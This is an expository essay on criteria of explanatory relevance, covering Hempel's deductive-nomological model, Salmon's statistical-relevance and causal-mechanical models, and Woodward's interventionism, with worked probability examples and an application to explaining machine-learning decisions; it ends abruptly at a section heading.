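# Causal and Probabilistic Difference-Making as Criteria of Explanatory Relevance in Science and in Explaining AI Decisions

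## What makes a fact relevant to an explanation

Scientific explanation is the practice of answering questions about why things happen, whether single events, such as a road accident, or general patterns, such as the tendency of monopolies to charge more than firms that compete. Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum, and what someone cites to explain it the explanans. Most of the facts surrounding an explanandum don't belong in the explanans. Suppose a car skidded because the driver was speeding on ice. A song was also playing on the radio, but a police report shouldn't give that as a reason for the skid. Explanatory relevance is what distinguishes facts that belong in the explanans, like the ice, from other true facts, like the song.

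Accuracy alone does not make a fact relevant to an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a field guide, which can describe a bird correctly without explaining anything about how the species develops or behaves. The same problem comes up in computing. When a program turns down a loan application, the applicant may want to know which entries on the form account for the refusal, and any answer presupposes some view of what makes an entry relevant.

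### The deductive-nomological model

The modern debate began when *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) proposed that an explanation is a kind of argument. Its premises, the explanans, are general laws and statements about the particular circumstances. Its conclusion, the explanandum, is a sentence describing what happened, though Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) also uses the word for the event itself. The proposal is called the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". Under this model, the conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include laws that the derivation needs, be testable at least in principle, and be true.

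Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column first drops and then climbs. The circumstances are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that the water is hot. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury, so the level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than glass does, and the level rises. Anyone who had known all this beforehand could have predicted the drop and the rise. Hempel and Oppenheim took that to be the point of explaining, and held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event took place.

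Hempel later extended the idea to statistical laws. On his account, we can explain a patient's quick recovery from a streptococcus infection by citing the facts that he took penicillin and that most such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. The recovery doesn't follow deductively from these premises, but they make it highly probable, which was enough for Hempel. In both versions, explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, given the laws and the circumstances.

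Like many empiricists of his time, Hempel thought causation itself needed analysis, so he did not simply require explanations to cite causes. He hoped to analyse causation through laws, which he took to be regularities that meet some further conditions. If every case of causation implies a regularity linking cause and effect, a theory of explanation in terms of laws already covers causal explanation. The problem with this approach is that regularities are too easy to find.

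### The flagpole and the pills

One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow on level ground from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains why the shadow is that long. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. But one can just as well deduce from a ten-metre shadow and the same angle that the pole is ten metres high. This second deduction also meets all four conditions, yet hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation of the pole's height. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* attributes the example to Sylvain Bromberger and gives the obvious diagnosis that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round.

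The other famous case concerns irrelevance rather than direction. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, imagines a man, John Jones, who has avoided becoming pregnant over the past year. He has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills, and every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy. The generalisation is true without exception, and the argument is valid and depends on the generalisation. But the pills don't explain why Jones avoided pregnancy, because men do not get pregnant whether or not they take them. Henry Kyburg had devised a similar case, in which the purported explanation for a sample of table salt dissolving in water is that someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves. The statistical version of the model has the same weakness. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but the vitamin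 C doesn't explain the recovery, because almost all colds clear up within a week anyway.

A defender of the model could deny that "men who take the pill do not get pregnant" is a law, but would then need a principled account of laws that excludes it and keeps the generalisations scientists rely on. Hempel admitted that he had no satisfactory account. Salmon concedes that technical devices can block the pills and hexed salt examples so long as the argument is deductive, but thinks the problem is more acute for statistical explanation. A device for removing unnecessary premises would not help with the flagpole, where the deduction needs every premise. Requiring the explanans to come before the explanandum would not solve the underlying problem either, because a falling barometer comes before the storm and allows people to predict it, but does not explain it.

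Hempel's mistake, according to Salmon, was to treat explanations as arguments. A valid argument stays valid however many premises one adds to it. Irrelevancies, Salmon wrote, are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". One response is to keep Hempel's conditions and add to them. Another is to give up the idea that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. Both responses require an account of what relevance is.

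### Three readings of "making a difference"

The pills, the spell and the vitamin C fail as explanations because they make no difference to the outcome. Salmon concludes that an adequate explanation gives information which "makes a difference" to the occurrence of the fact in question. Michael Strevens, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes, likewise holds that a causal explanation of an event includes all and only the causal influences that made a difference to it. On his theory, which influences these are depends on exactly what is being explained. Most of the fine detail of a rock's impact is irrelevant to why a window shattered, since it affected only how the glass broke, but it is relevant to why the cracks ran the way they did.

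So far there is wide agreement. The dispute is about what "making a difference" amounts to, and there are three main readings:

- **Probability.** A fact C is relevant to an outcome E if learning C changes the probability of E, that is, if P(E|C) differs from P(E); Salmon made this idea the basis of his statistical-relevance model.
- **Intervention.** C is relevant to E if changing C from outside, without directly disturbing anything else, would change E or its probability; the philosopher James Woodward has given the standard definition of such a change.
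- **Single-case counterfactual.** C is relevant to E if, on this particular occasion, E would not have occurred had C not occurred.

On all three readings, the pills are irrelevant to Jones. His probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them, taking them away would not change that probability, and he would not have become pregnant that year if he had never taken them. The probability reading needs a qualification, because probabilities belong to populations. In a population of men and women together, taking the pill is associated with a lower rate of pregnancy. The association vanishes only when we consider men alone, so whether the pills count as relevant on this reading depends on which group we put Jones in.

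The flagpole example shows how the probabilistic reading differs from the interventionist and counterfactual ones. Probabilistic relevance is symmetric, so if learning C raises the probability of E, then learning E raises the probability of C. A long shadow is evidence of a tall pole just as a tall pole is evidence of a long shadow, and we can't tell from the probabilities alone which explains the other. We can tell by intervening. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole. The counterfactual reading gives the same verdict only if we rule out backtracking, which is reasoning that if the shadow had been shorter, the pole would have had to be shorter too. Counterfactual theories of causation usually forbid such reasoning.

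The counterfactual reading also risks counting too many facts as relevant. A boy who became a juvenile delinquent would not have done so if he had never been born, but as Salmon remarks, his birth does nothing to explain his delinquency. All boys have been born, so being born does not change the probability that a boy becomes delinquent.

### Observing a barometer and moving its needle

In the barometer example, the probability and intervention readings give different results, and we can calculate how they differ with a causal model. A causal model consists of variables, a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and, for each variable, an equation or a set of probabilities that specifies how it depends on its direct causes.

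Take a model with three variables, each of which is either true or false on a given day. L is low atmospheric pressure, B is a fall in the barometer, and S is a storm. One arrow runs from L to B and another from L to S, and there is no arrow between B and S. Low pressure has probability 0.2. The remaining probabilities depend on it:

| | Pressure is low | Pressure is not low |
|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls (B) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
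| Storm comes (S) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The overall probability of a storm is an average over the two kinds of day:

P(S) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

Now suppose that someone looks at the barometer and sees that it has fallen. To find the probability of a storm given that observation, we divide the probability that both things happen by the probability that the barometer falls:

P(B) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

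P(B and S) = 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.152

P(S|B) = 0.152 / 0.26 ≈ 0.58

A fall in the barometer raises the probability of a storm from 0.24 to about 0.58, so the barometer is relevant to the storm on the probability reading, at least in this simple form.

But the barometer's fall is relevant only as a sign of the pressure. Whatever the barometer does, the probability of a storm is 0.8 once we know that the pressure is low, and 0.1 once we know that it is not. In symbols, P(S|L and B) = P(S|L) = 0.8. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the term "screening off" for this relation, so we say that L screens off B from S. B does not screen off L from S, because if we have seen the barometer fall and then learn that the pressure is low, the probability of a storm still rises from 0.58 to 0.8. Low pressure is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two of its effects correlate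 although neither affects the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses the barometer to illustrate both screening off and confounding.

A defender of the probability reading can use screening off to handle the barometer case by comparing days with the same pressure. But if we have recorded only barometer readings and storms, we can't make this comparison, and the barometer still looks relevant.

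To intervene on a variable, rather than observe it, is to set it to some value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system to run as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Researchers attempt an intervention in a randomised drug trial, where a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer influence who gets treatment, as they normally would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), we work out the result of an intervention by deleting every arrow that points into the variable we set, fixing its value, and keeping all the other probabilities as they were.

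In the storm model, do(B) means pushing the needle down by hand. The arrow from L to B goes, so the 0.9 and the 0.1 in the first row of the table no longer apply, and the needle is down with probability 1 on both kinds of day:

P(S|do(B)) = 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.24

Pushing the barometer's needle down or holding it up leaves the probability of a storm at 0.24, the same as on a day when nobody has touched or consulted the instrument. Seeing the needle fall raises the probability of a storm because it raises the probability that the pressure is low from 0.2 to about 0.69. Pushing the needle down gives no evidence about the pressure. By the intervention criterion, the barometer is therefore irrelevant to the storm, while the pressure is highly relevant, since P(S|do(L)) is 0.8 and P(S|do(not L)) is 0.1.

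All of this relied on the arrows, which the probabilities do not determine. Suppose instead that barometers control the weather, so that B affects L and L affects S. Let the barometer fall with probability 0.26, and let low pressure occur with probability 0.69 after a fall and 0.03 otherwise. Up to rounding, every combination of the three variables is then exactly as frequent as before, and L still screens off B from S, but P(S|do(B)) is now 0.58. A meteorologist who only observed could not tell which of the two worlds she lived in, however much data she collected. She would need background knowledge about how barometers work, or she would have to move the needle. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define their field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and stress that it needs extra assumptions.

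The counterfactual reading requires still more information. Suppose that last Tuesday the pressure was low, the needle fell and a storm came. The storm did not depend on the needle, because a different reading would have left the storm as it was. But the model does not determine whether there would have been a storm without the low pressure. Storms come on 10 per cent of days without low pressure, and whatever causes them might have caused one on Tuesday anyway. If we assume that these other factors are independent of the pressure, the probability that Tuesday's storm depended on the low pressure is between 0.875 and 1, and we cannot narrow that range using the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models derives the same kind of bounds for a worker who develops lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. We can therefore know precisely how an intervention would change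 the probability of an outcome without knowing whether a particular outcome depended on a particular cause.

### A model as a function

For the purposes of explanation, a machine-learning model is a function f. It takes a list x of input features, such as the entries on a loan form, the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, and returns an output f(x), such as a decision, a score or a probability. Training has adjusted the function so that its outputs fit past examples.

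The distinction between the barometer and the pressure matters for tools that explain such models. According to *FADO* (Masiak and Sejdinovic, 2026), standard methods test whether a feature helps to predict an outcome, but one may instead want to know whether manipulating the feature would change the outcome. *FADO* measures this effect as the average outcome with the feature set to one value, minus the average with it set to another. For the barometer and the storm, that difference is 0.24 − 0.24, or zero.

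One can also ask about the function itself. Suppose a storm-warning program has the barometer as its only input, and its training has gone perfectly. Then f returns 0.58 when the needle has fallen and about 0.12 when it has not. Pushing the needle down by hand changes the program's output from 0.12 to 0.58, but the chance of a storm is still 0.24.

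## Statistical relevance as the criterion

In 1971 Salmon turned the probability reading into a full theory of explanation, the statistical-relevance model. He starts from the form of the question. Nobody asks why "this thing" disappeared. A doctor asks why this streptococcus infection disappeared. In general, we ask why some x that belongs to a class A also has a property B. The class A, known as the reference class, is the population in which we work out the probabilities, and the question itself supplies it. An answer has three parts:

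1. the prior probability of B, which is its probability among all members of A;
2. a division of A into cells, with the probability of B in each, such that no two cells have the same probability and no further factor would change the probability within a cell;
3. the cell to which x belongs.

Salmon calls a cell homogeneous if no further factor divides it into parts with different probabilities of B. A factor doesn't count if identifying it requires already knowing the outcome. Otherwise "patients who are well by Friday" would be a cell with probability 1, and every division would be trivial.

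Anyone who identifies probabilities with frequencies already had to decide how finely to divide a population. A man's chance of living another ten years depends on whether we class him as an American, as a forty-two-year-old, or as a steeplejack with advanced lung cancer. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Salmon prefers the broadest homogeneous class, which means dividing only by factors that change the chance of survival, such as age, occupation and health, and ignoring eye colour and number plates.

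### The strep patient

Suppose that two things affect whether someone with a strep infection recovers quickly: whether the patient takes penicillin, and whether the strain resists it. The following probabilities of a quick recovery are invented:

| | Non-resistant strain | Resistant strain |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No penicillin | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose also that 60 per cent of patients take penicillin and have a non-resistant strain. The prior probability of a quick recovery is then

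P(recovery) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

The table has four entries, but the model allows only two cells. Three of the combinations share the probability 0.4, so dividing them from one another would make no difference to recovery. One cell contains the treated patients with a non-resistant strain, and the other contains everybody else. To explain why a particular patient in the first cell recovered quickly, we give the prior probability of 0.70, the two cells with their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the fact that this patient is in the 0.9 cell. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which works through the same case without numbers, at one point prints the patient's cell as treated and resistant. That is a slip, since treated patients with a resistant strain do not form a cell of their own.)

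The ban on idle divisions also removes the dissolving spell from the explanation. Samples of all sorts of substances can be divided into hexed table salt and everything else. The hexed salt all dissolves, so that cell is homogeneous. But "everything else" mixes unhexed salt, which always dissolves, with sand and gold, which never do. Dividing the samples by whether they are salt leaves a less mixed remainder, and the spell is no longer part of the division.

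If the question is why this sample of *table salt* dissolved, however, the reference class is already homogeneous and needs no dividing. The only answer available under the model is that all salt dissolves. Salmon accepted that explanations based on a scientific theory, such as a theory of chemical bonds, might have quite a different structure.

### Improbable outcomes

Unlike Hempel's account, the statistical-relevance model does not require an explanation to make the outcome highly probable. Paresis, a disorder of the brain, develops only in people with untreated latent syphilis, and only in a small percentage of them. A patient with untreated syphilis is therefore unlikely to develop paresis, though much more likely to than people in general. Salmon holds that the syphilis still explains the paresis.

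Salmon uses a case from physics to answer the objection that this is only part of an explanation, and that medicine will some day find out what distinguishes the unlucky few. In an alloy of uranium-238 and lead-206, a single atom decays during a given minute. We can explain the decay by pointing out that the atom was uranium, because lead-206 is stable. Yet uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so the chance that a given uranium atom decays in a given minute is about 3 in 10^16. As far as physicists know, no further fact distinguishes the uranium atoms that are about to decay from the rest.

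The explanans does not even have to raise the probability of what it explains. In a game with two crooked pennies, used equally often, one lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so the prior probability of heads is 0.5. If the second penny is tossed and lands heads, citing that penny lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon still counts it as an explanation. If a fair penny is added to the game and lands heads, citing it leaves the probability at 0.5. Salmon says this explains the result too, because it places the toss in the right cell.

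The same facts can therefore explain opposite outcomes. One in ten of the treated patients with a non-resistant strain does not recover quickly. To explain this, we would cite the same prior probability, the same two cells, and the same cell membership as we would for a patient who did. Many people find this hard to accept, because they expect an explanation of a recovery to give a reason why the patient recovered *rather than* stayed ill. The defence is that no such reason exists in a truly homogeneous cell. Nothing distinguishes the patients who recover from those who don't, so we understand the rarer outcome as well as we understand the common one.

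This defence works for uranium atoms but is much weaker for strep patients, who surely differ in ways that nobody has recorded. Salmon himself suspected that undiscovered causes determine which infections respond to penicillin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that statistical models of juvenile delinquency use deterministic equations with an error term added, rather than treating delinquency as irreducibly chancy. Hardly any explanation in medicine or social science will qualify if we insist on true homogeneity, as Salmon preferred to. Such explanations do qualify if we settle for cells that are homogeneous as far as anyone knows, but then we can no longer say that there is nothing more to understand about why one patient recovered and another did not.

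### Spoiled food and a cancelled play

Salmon adds a rule to exclude symptoms such as the falling barometer. If one factor screens off another from the outcome, the explanation must use the first and drop the second. An explanation of a storm must therefore cite the low pressure and leave out the barometer reading.

The rule can remove causes as well as symptoms. Suppose a child catches measles after playing with an infected friend. Once we know that the virus is in the child's body, how it got there makes no further difference to the probability of measles. The virus therefore screens off the exposure, and the rule removes the exposure from the explanation. But most parents who asked why their child had measles would accept the exposure as an explanation.

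The effects of an outcome are a more serious problem for the criterion. In another of Salmon's examples, the two leading actors of a theatre company eat the same spoiled food, both fall ill, and the company cancels the performance. For the criterion to explain the illness by what came before it, the food would have to screen off the cancellation from the illness. In the ordinary statistics it doesn't, because spoiled food does not make everyone ill. Even when we know that the actors ate it, learning that the performance was cancelled makes it more likely that they are ill.

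Salmon responds that "experiment must be admitted". The theatre could hire substitutes who eat elsewhere, so that the play goes on whether or not the leads are ill, or it could cancel performances regardless of anyone's health. Then a cancellation carries no information about illness, and the food does screen off the cancellation. This gets the right answer, but only by changing the system that produced the statistics. Salmon is already using the intervention criterion when he sums up the asymmetry: tampering with the food changes how often the actors fall ill, while tampering with the cancellations does not.

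### Causes that raise probabilities

Other philosophers used probabilities to define causation itself. Their starting point was that C causes E if E is more probable given C than given its absence, that is, if P(E|C) > P(E|not C). As it stands, this makes the barometer a cause of the storm, and the storm a cause of the barometer's fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the repair that Reichenbach proposed in a book of 1956 and that Patrick Suppes reached independently in 1970. C causes E if

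- C comes before E,
- C raises the probability of E, and
- nothing that happens before C, or at the same time, screens C off from E.

Because of its time limit, the last condition doesn't exclude remote causes. For example, unprotected sex causes AIDS only through HIV infection, and among people with HIV, the risk of AIDS doesn't depend on how they caught it. The infection therefore screens off unprotected sex from AIDS, but this doesn't exclude unprotected sex as a cause because the infection comes later.

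Around 1980 Nancy Cartwright and Brian Skyrms pointed out that a cause can fail the second condition. The standard illustration, though not theirs, comes from a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. These are the success rates as statisticians usually quote them:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
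| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because most patients given A had large stones, which are harder to treat, while most given B had small ones. If we go by the bottom row, choosing A over B lowers the probability of success.

Cartwright's solution was to require that a cause raise the probability of its effect in every background context, meaning every combination of the other factors that influence the effect. When we hold the size of the stone fixed, A does better. *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance* (Hitchcock, 1993) gives the same reason for holding background factors fixed, using smoking as the example. If smokers were exposed to asbestos less often than other people, they might get less lung cancer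 overall, even though smoking raised the risk both with and without asbestos exposure.

Must the cause raise the probability in literally every context? John Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers against lung cancer. Finding such a gene would hardly lead us to deny that smoking causes cancer, so he proposed averaging over the contexts, each weighted by how common it is. Applied to the kidney stones, where 51 per cent of all 700 patients had small ones, this gives

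Treatment A: 0.51 × 0.93 + 0.49 × 0.73 ≈ 0.83

Treatment B: 0.51 × 0.87 + 0.49 × 0.69 ≈ 0.78

which reverses the order of the bottom row. Ellery Eells kept the stricter requirement and called smoking a "mixed" cause in a population that includes carriers of the gene, a positive cause among people without it, and a negative cause among carriers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this to be largely a dispute about how to use the word "cause". For explanatory relevance it matters little, since on both views smoking is relevant to cancer.

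### Which factors to hold fixed

The choice of background factors matters much more, and the probabilities do not determine it. The numbers in the kidney-stone table could also describe a different study, in which a coin flip decides each patient's treatment and the rows record whether the patient has mild or severe inflammation the day after. Mild inflammation takes the place of small stones. Treatment B then leaves 270 of its 350 patients with mild inflammation, and treatment A only 87.

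In this version B is the better treatment. It works largely by keeping inflammation down, and patients with mild inflammation do well. If we compare only patients with the same degree of inflammation, we hide B's main benefit. So we should go by the bottom row, where B wins by 83 per cent to 78, and not by the two rows above it. With stone size it was the other way round, because the size of a stone comes before the treatment and can influence the choice of it, whereas inflammation is one of the treatment's effects. We can't calculate from the table which of these stories is true.

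In Cartwright's and Eells's theories, we test whether C causes E by holding fixed the other causes of E, except those that C itself brings about. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, we must not hold the tar fixed, or smoking will seem not to cause cancer. But to follow this rule, we must already know a good deal about what causes what. Cartwright and Eells accepted this and gave up on defining causation by probabilities alone.

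### Chains and common causes

The storm model has already shown one case in which a chain and a common cause produce the same frequencies. The result is general. Suppose that B screens off A from C, either because A affects B and B affects C, or because B affects both. To get the probability of any combination of values, we multiply the probability of each variable given its direct causes:

Chain: P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B)

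Common cause: P(A, B, C) = P(B) × P(A|B) × P(C|B)

P(A) × P(B|A) and P(B) × P(A|B) both equal the probability of A and B together, so a structure in which B causes both A and C can generate any set of probabilities that a chain from A through B to C can. The same holds for the chain that runs backwards from C to A. Yet A helps to bring C about in the forward chain and has no influence on it in the common-cause structure. Anyone who explains C by its statistical relevance relations will give the same explanation in both cases.

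Some causal structures do produce a distinctive statistical pattern. An empty fuel tank and a dead battery can each stop a car from starting, and the two are generally unrelated. Once we know that the car won't start, though, finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely. Two causes of a common effect are independent until we learn about the effect, a pattern that neither a chain nor a common cause produces. Many of the algorithms that infer causal structure from data search for this pattern.

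Knowing the order of events also reduces the underdetermination. Pearl proved that the probabilities determine a single causal graph if we know which variables come earlier, the data include every common cause, every combination of values has some chance of occurring, and the graph meets two general conditions linking causes to probabilities. The requirement about common causes is the hardest to meet in practice, because researchers can seldom be sure that they have recorded them all.

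Statistical relevance can also miss a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gene that codes for a protein and suppresses another gene that codes for the same protein. If the two influences cancel exactly, the protein is just as likely to be present whether or not the first gene is active. Yet when the first gene is active, it is the one making the protein.

### Salmon's turn to causal processes

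Salmon admitted in 1971 that he would have serious misgivings about his model if nobody could analyse causation in statistical terms. By 1978 he had given the model up as a complete account of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* quotes his new view that a list of relevant factors does not provide "much of anything in the way of an explanation" unless causes explain why those factors are relevant.

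He also came to think that screening off is not a reliable mark of a common cause. When a photon of known energy strikes an electron, the photon leaves with part of the energy and the electron with the rest. The collision is the common cause of both energies, but knowing that it occurred doesn't make them independent. They must add up to the photon's original energy, so we can work out one from the other.

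His replacement, the causal-mechanical model of 1984, explains an event by tracing the physical processes and interactions that led up to it. A process is causal if it can transmit a mark, meaning a change that persists without further interference. For example, the beam of a rotating spotlight in the middle of a round room is a causal process, because a red filter in front of the lamp turns the beam red all the way to the wall. The spot of light moving along the wall isn't one, because red cellophane taped to one place on the wall turns the spot red only while it passes that place. A causal interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and both remain changed afterwards, as when two cars collide.

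Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, uses an example from Ellis Crasnow to show what causal processes add to statistics. A businesswoman usually takes the eight o'clock bus and makes herself instant coffee at the office. On days when she takes the seven o'clock bus, a colleague from another site is there to meet her, and there is freshly brewed coffee. The early bus is statistically related to both the colleague and the coffee, as a common cause would be, but no causal process connects her boarding it to the brewing. The real common cause is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before. A defender of the statistical approach could answer that the appointment screens off the early bus from the colleague and the coffee. Showing this requires data on appointments, with enough days when she has an appointment but misses the early bus, or takes it without having one.

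Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, argued that the new model fails where Hempel's had failed. A pool player chalks her cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The cue gives the cue ball both momentum and a spot of blue chalk. The ball carries both changes along with it, so each is a mark, and either is enough to make the moving ball a causal process. But only the momentum is relevant to the eight ball's landing in the pocket. We can trace the processes and learn that the cue ball mattered without learning which of its properties mattered.

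The old counterexamples raise the same problem. If the witch touches the salt with her wand, the wand and the salt interact causally. When John Jones swallows his wife's pills, they dissolve and enter his blood, and every step is a genuine physical process.

By the time Hitchcock wrote, Salmon had replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum and electric charge, whose total stays the same in a closed system. Salmon now defined a causal process as one that transmits a conserved quantity. Hitchcock replied that the cue ball transmits linear momentum, angular momentum and charge, but only the linear momentum is relevant to where the eight ball ends up.

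Salmon conceded the point. He compared his theory to a map of a telephone network, which shows the lines and connections but not the messages. His final position was that explanation requires both statistical relevance and connecting processes. This excludes the chalk from the explanation, since chalked balls go into pockets no more often than clean ones struck in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the combination may not work in general. Different causal claims can imply the same statistics, and tracing processes will not always decide between them, because a process can connect two events without showing which properties of one affect which properties of the other.

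### What probabilities still contribute

The probabilistic view is most persuasive for outcomes that are irreducibly a matter of chance. A uranium atom decays when an alpha particle escapes from its nucleus. By Salmon's figures, the particle hits the barrier around the nucleus about 10^21 times a second, with about a 1 in 10^38 chance of getting through each time. Over enough billions of years it will almost certainly escape, which explains why such atoms decay at all, but not why the particle got through on a particular collision. Salmon answers that every collision has that small chance and there is nothing more to say, while on Hempel's account the escape has no explanation.

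The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a third option, that quantum mechanics may explain why the escape has the probability it has without explaining the escape. The explanandum would then be the probability, which follows deductively from the theory, and no special account of statistical explanation would be needed. Salmon's own examples support different answers about whether the individual event is explained. In the alloy of uranium and lead, "because it was uranium" seems to explain why this atom decayed, since a lead atom would not have. Salmon also considers a mixture of uranium-238 and polonium-214, which has a half-life of less than a thousandth of a second. If an atom in that mixture decays and turns out to be uranium, its being uranium made the decay far less likely, which sounds more like a reason to be surprised by the decay than an explanation of it.

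Probabilities also show whether a known cause promotes or inhibits its effect. They can't express everything about how smoking causes cancer, such as what happens in the lungs, but Hitchcock argues that they capture the sense in which smoking promotes cancer rather than inhibiting it. He adds that comparing a factor's presence with its absence is often too crude to show even that. Suppose patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose of a drug and 0.9 on a strong dose. If placebos and strong doses are equally common, patients who don't get the moderate dose recover with probability 0.55, so the moderate dose seems to hinder recovery. If there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses, it seems to help. But whether a drug works can't depend on how many other people receive a placebo. Hitchcock therefore proposes giving the probability of recovery at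 each dose instead of asking whether the moderate dose is a cause.

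## Relevance as what would change under intervention

Salmon had to appeal to an experiment to rule out a cancelled play as an explanation of the actors' illness. Woodward bases his whole theory of explanation on such experiments, real or hypothetical. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds that X causes Y if, in at least some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X would change Y or the probability of Y. On this view, we explain an outcome by citing the causes on which it depends in this way. The theory therefore depends on what counts as an intervention.

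### Four conditions on an intervention

The idea that a cause is a means of producing its effect is older than Woodward's work. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. *Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two cases where freedom isn't enough. An experimenter might freely decide to push a barometer's needle down whenever she sees that the pressure is low, and storms would then follow her pushes because low pressure leads to both. Or a doctor might freely give patients a useless drug, and they might recover because being treated does them good. Neither the needle's position nor the drug causes the outcome, even though the action is free and the outcome follows it.

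Woodward therefore leaves agents out of the definition. Let I be whatever changes X. I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. I alone determines the value of X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it;
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
3. nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
4. I leaves every other cause of Y as it was, except those that lie on the path from X to Y.

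In a drug trial, I is the procedure that decides who takes the drug. The first condition fails if patients in the control group buy the drug elsewhere, and the second fails if the procedure has a placebo effect. The third fails if doctors pick the strongest patients for treatment, because strength then influences both the choice and the recovery. The fourth fails if the nursing improves at the same time. None of the conditions requires a human agent, so a natural event can also be an intervention, as scientists recognise when they speak of natural experiments.

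Pearl's do(X = x) sets X to x by stipulation, whether or not any process could give it that value. Woodward's conditions describe the process that changes X, so they raise the question of whether such a process is possible.

### The charged wire

On Woodward's account, an explanation of why Y has its actual value contains the actual value of X and a generalisation linking Y to X. The value of Y follows from these, much as in Hempel's model. Woodward adds the requirement that the generalisation correctly specify how Y would have differed if an intervention had given X some other value. He calls questions about such differences "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

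The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. At a distance r from the wire, the strength of the electric field is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per metre and ε₀ is a constant. Anyone who knows λ and r can deduce the field. The same formula also shows that doubling the charge density would double the field, and that moving twice as far away would halve it. Coulomb's law, from which physicists derive the formula, covers further changes. With it we can work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plate. The charge density and the shape of the wire therefore belong in the explanation.

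Suppose the wire is green. Every long, straight, green wire with this charge density produces this field, and the field at r follows from that generalisation as validly as from the other. But painting the wire red would leave the field unchanged, so its colour is irrelevant. If the red paint carried a charge, the field would change, but this would not make colour relevant, because the painting would affect the field by a route that bypasses colour, violating the second condition.

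### Invariance instead of laws

Hempel required explanations to cite laws, so his defenders have to show that "men who take birth control pills don't get pregnant" isn't a law. Woodward doesn't need to decide whether it is, because the pills make no difference to a man's chance of pregnancy.

Woodward requires invariance in place of lawfulness. A generalisation is invariant under an intervention on X if it still holds once the intervention has given X a new value. Hooke's law, F = −kX, relates the force with which a spring pulls back to how far it is stretched. If k is 100 newtons per metre, the spring pulls back with 10 newtons at ten centimetres and 20 newtons at twenty. At some greater distance the spring breaks, and the equation no longer describes it. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², is invariant over a far wider range of masses and distances, though it too fails where the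 effects of general relativity become important. Both generalisations can explain, but the gravitational law lets us answer more questions about what would have happened, which Woodward counts as an explanatory advantage.

The correlation between barometer readings and storms isn't invariant under any intervention on the barometer, so it doesn't explain storms. Generalisations that are invariant under some interventions can be more or less so. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that treating invariance as a matter of degree suits sciences such as biology and economics, where useful generalisations often have exceptions or hold only for a limited time and place. Under the older view that all explanation requires laws, biologists and economists had to either call such generalisations laws or admit that they had explained nothing.

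A generalisation can also be stable under changes in conditions it doesn't mention. For example, smoking causes lung cancer in people with many different diets. But Woodward thinks invariance under interventions on the cause itself matters most for explanation.

### A pill that both causes and prevents thrombosis

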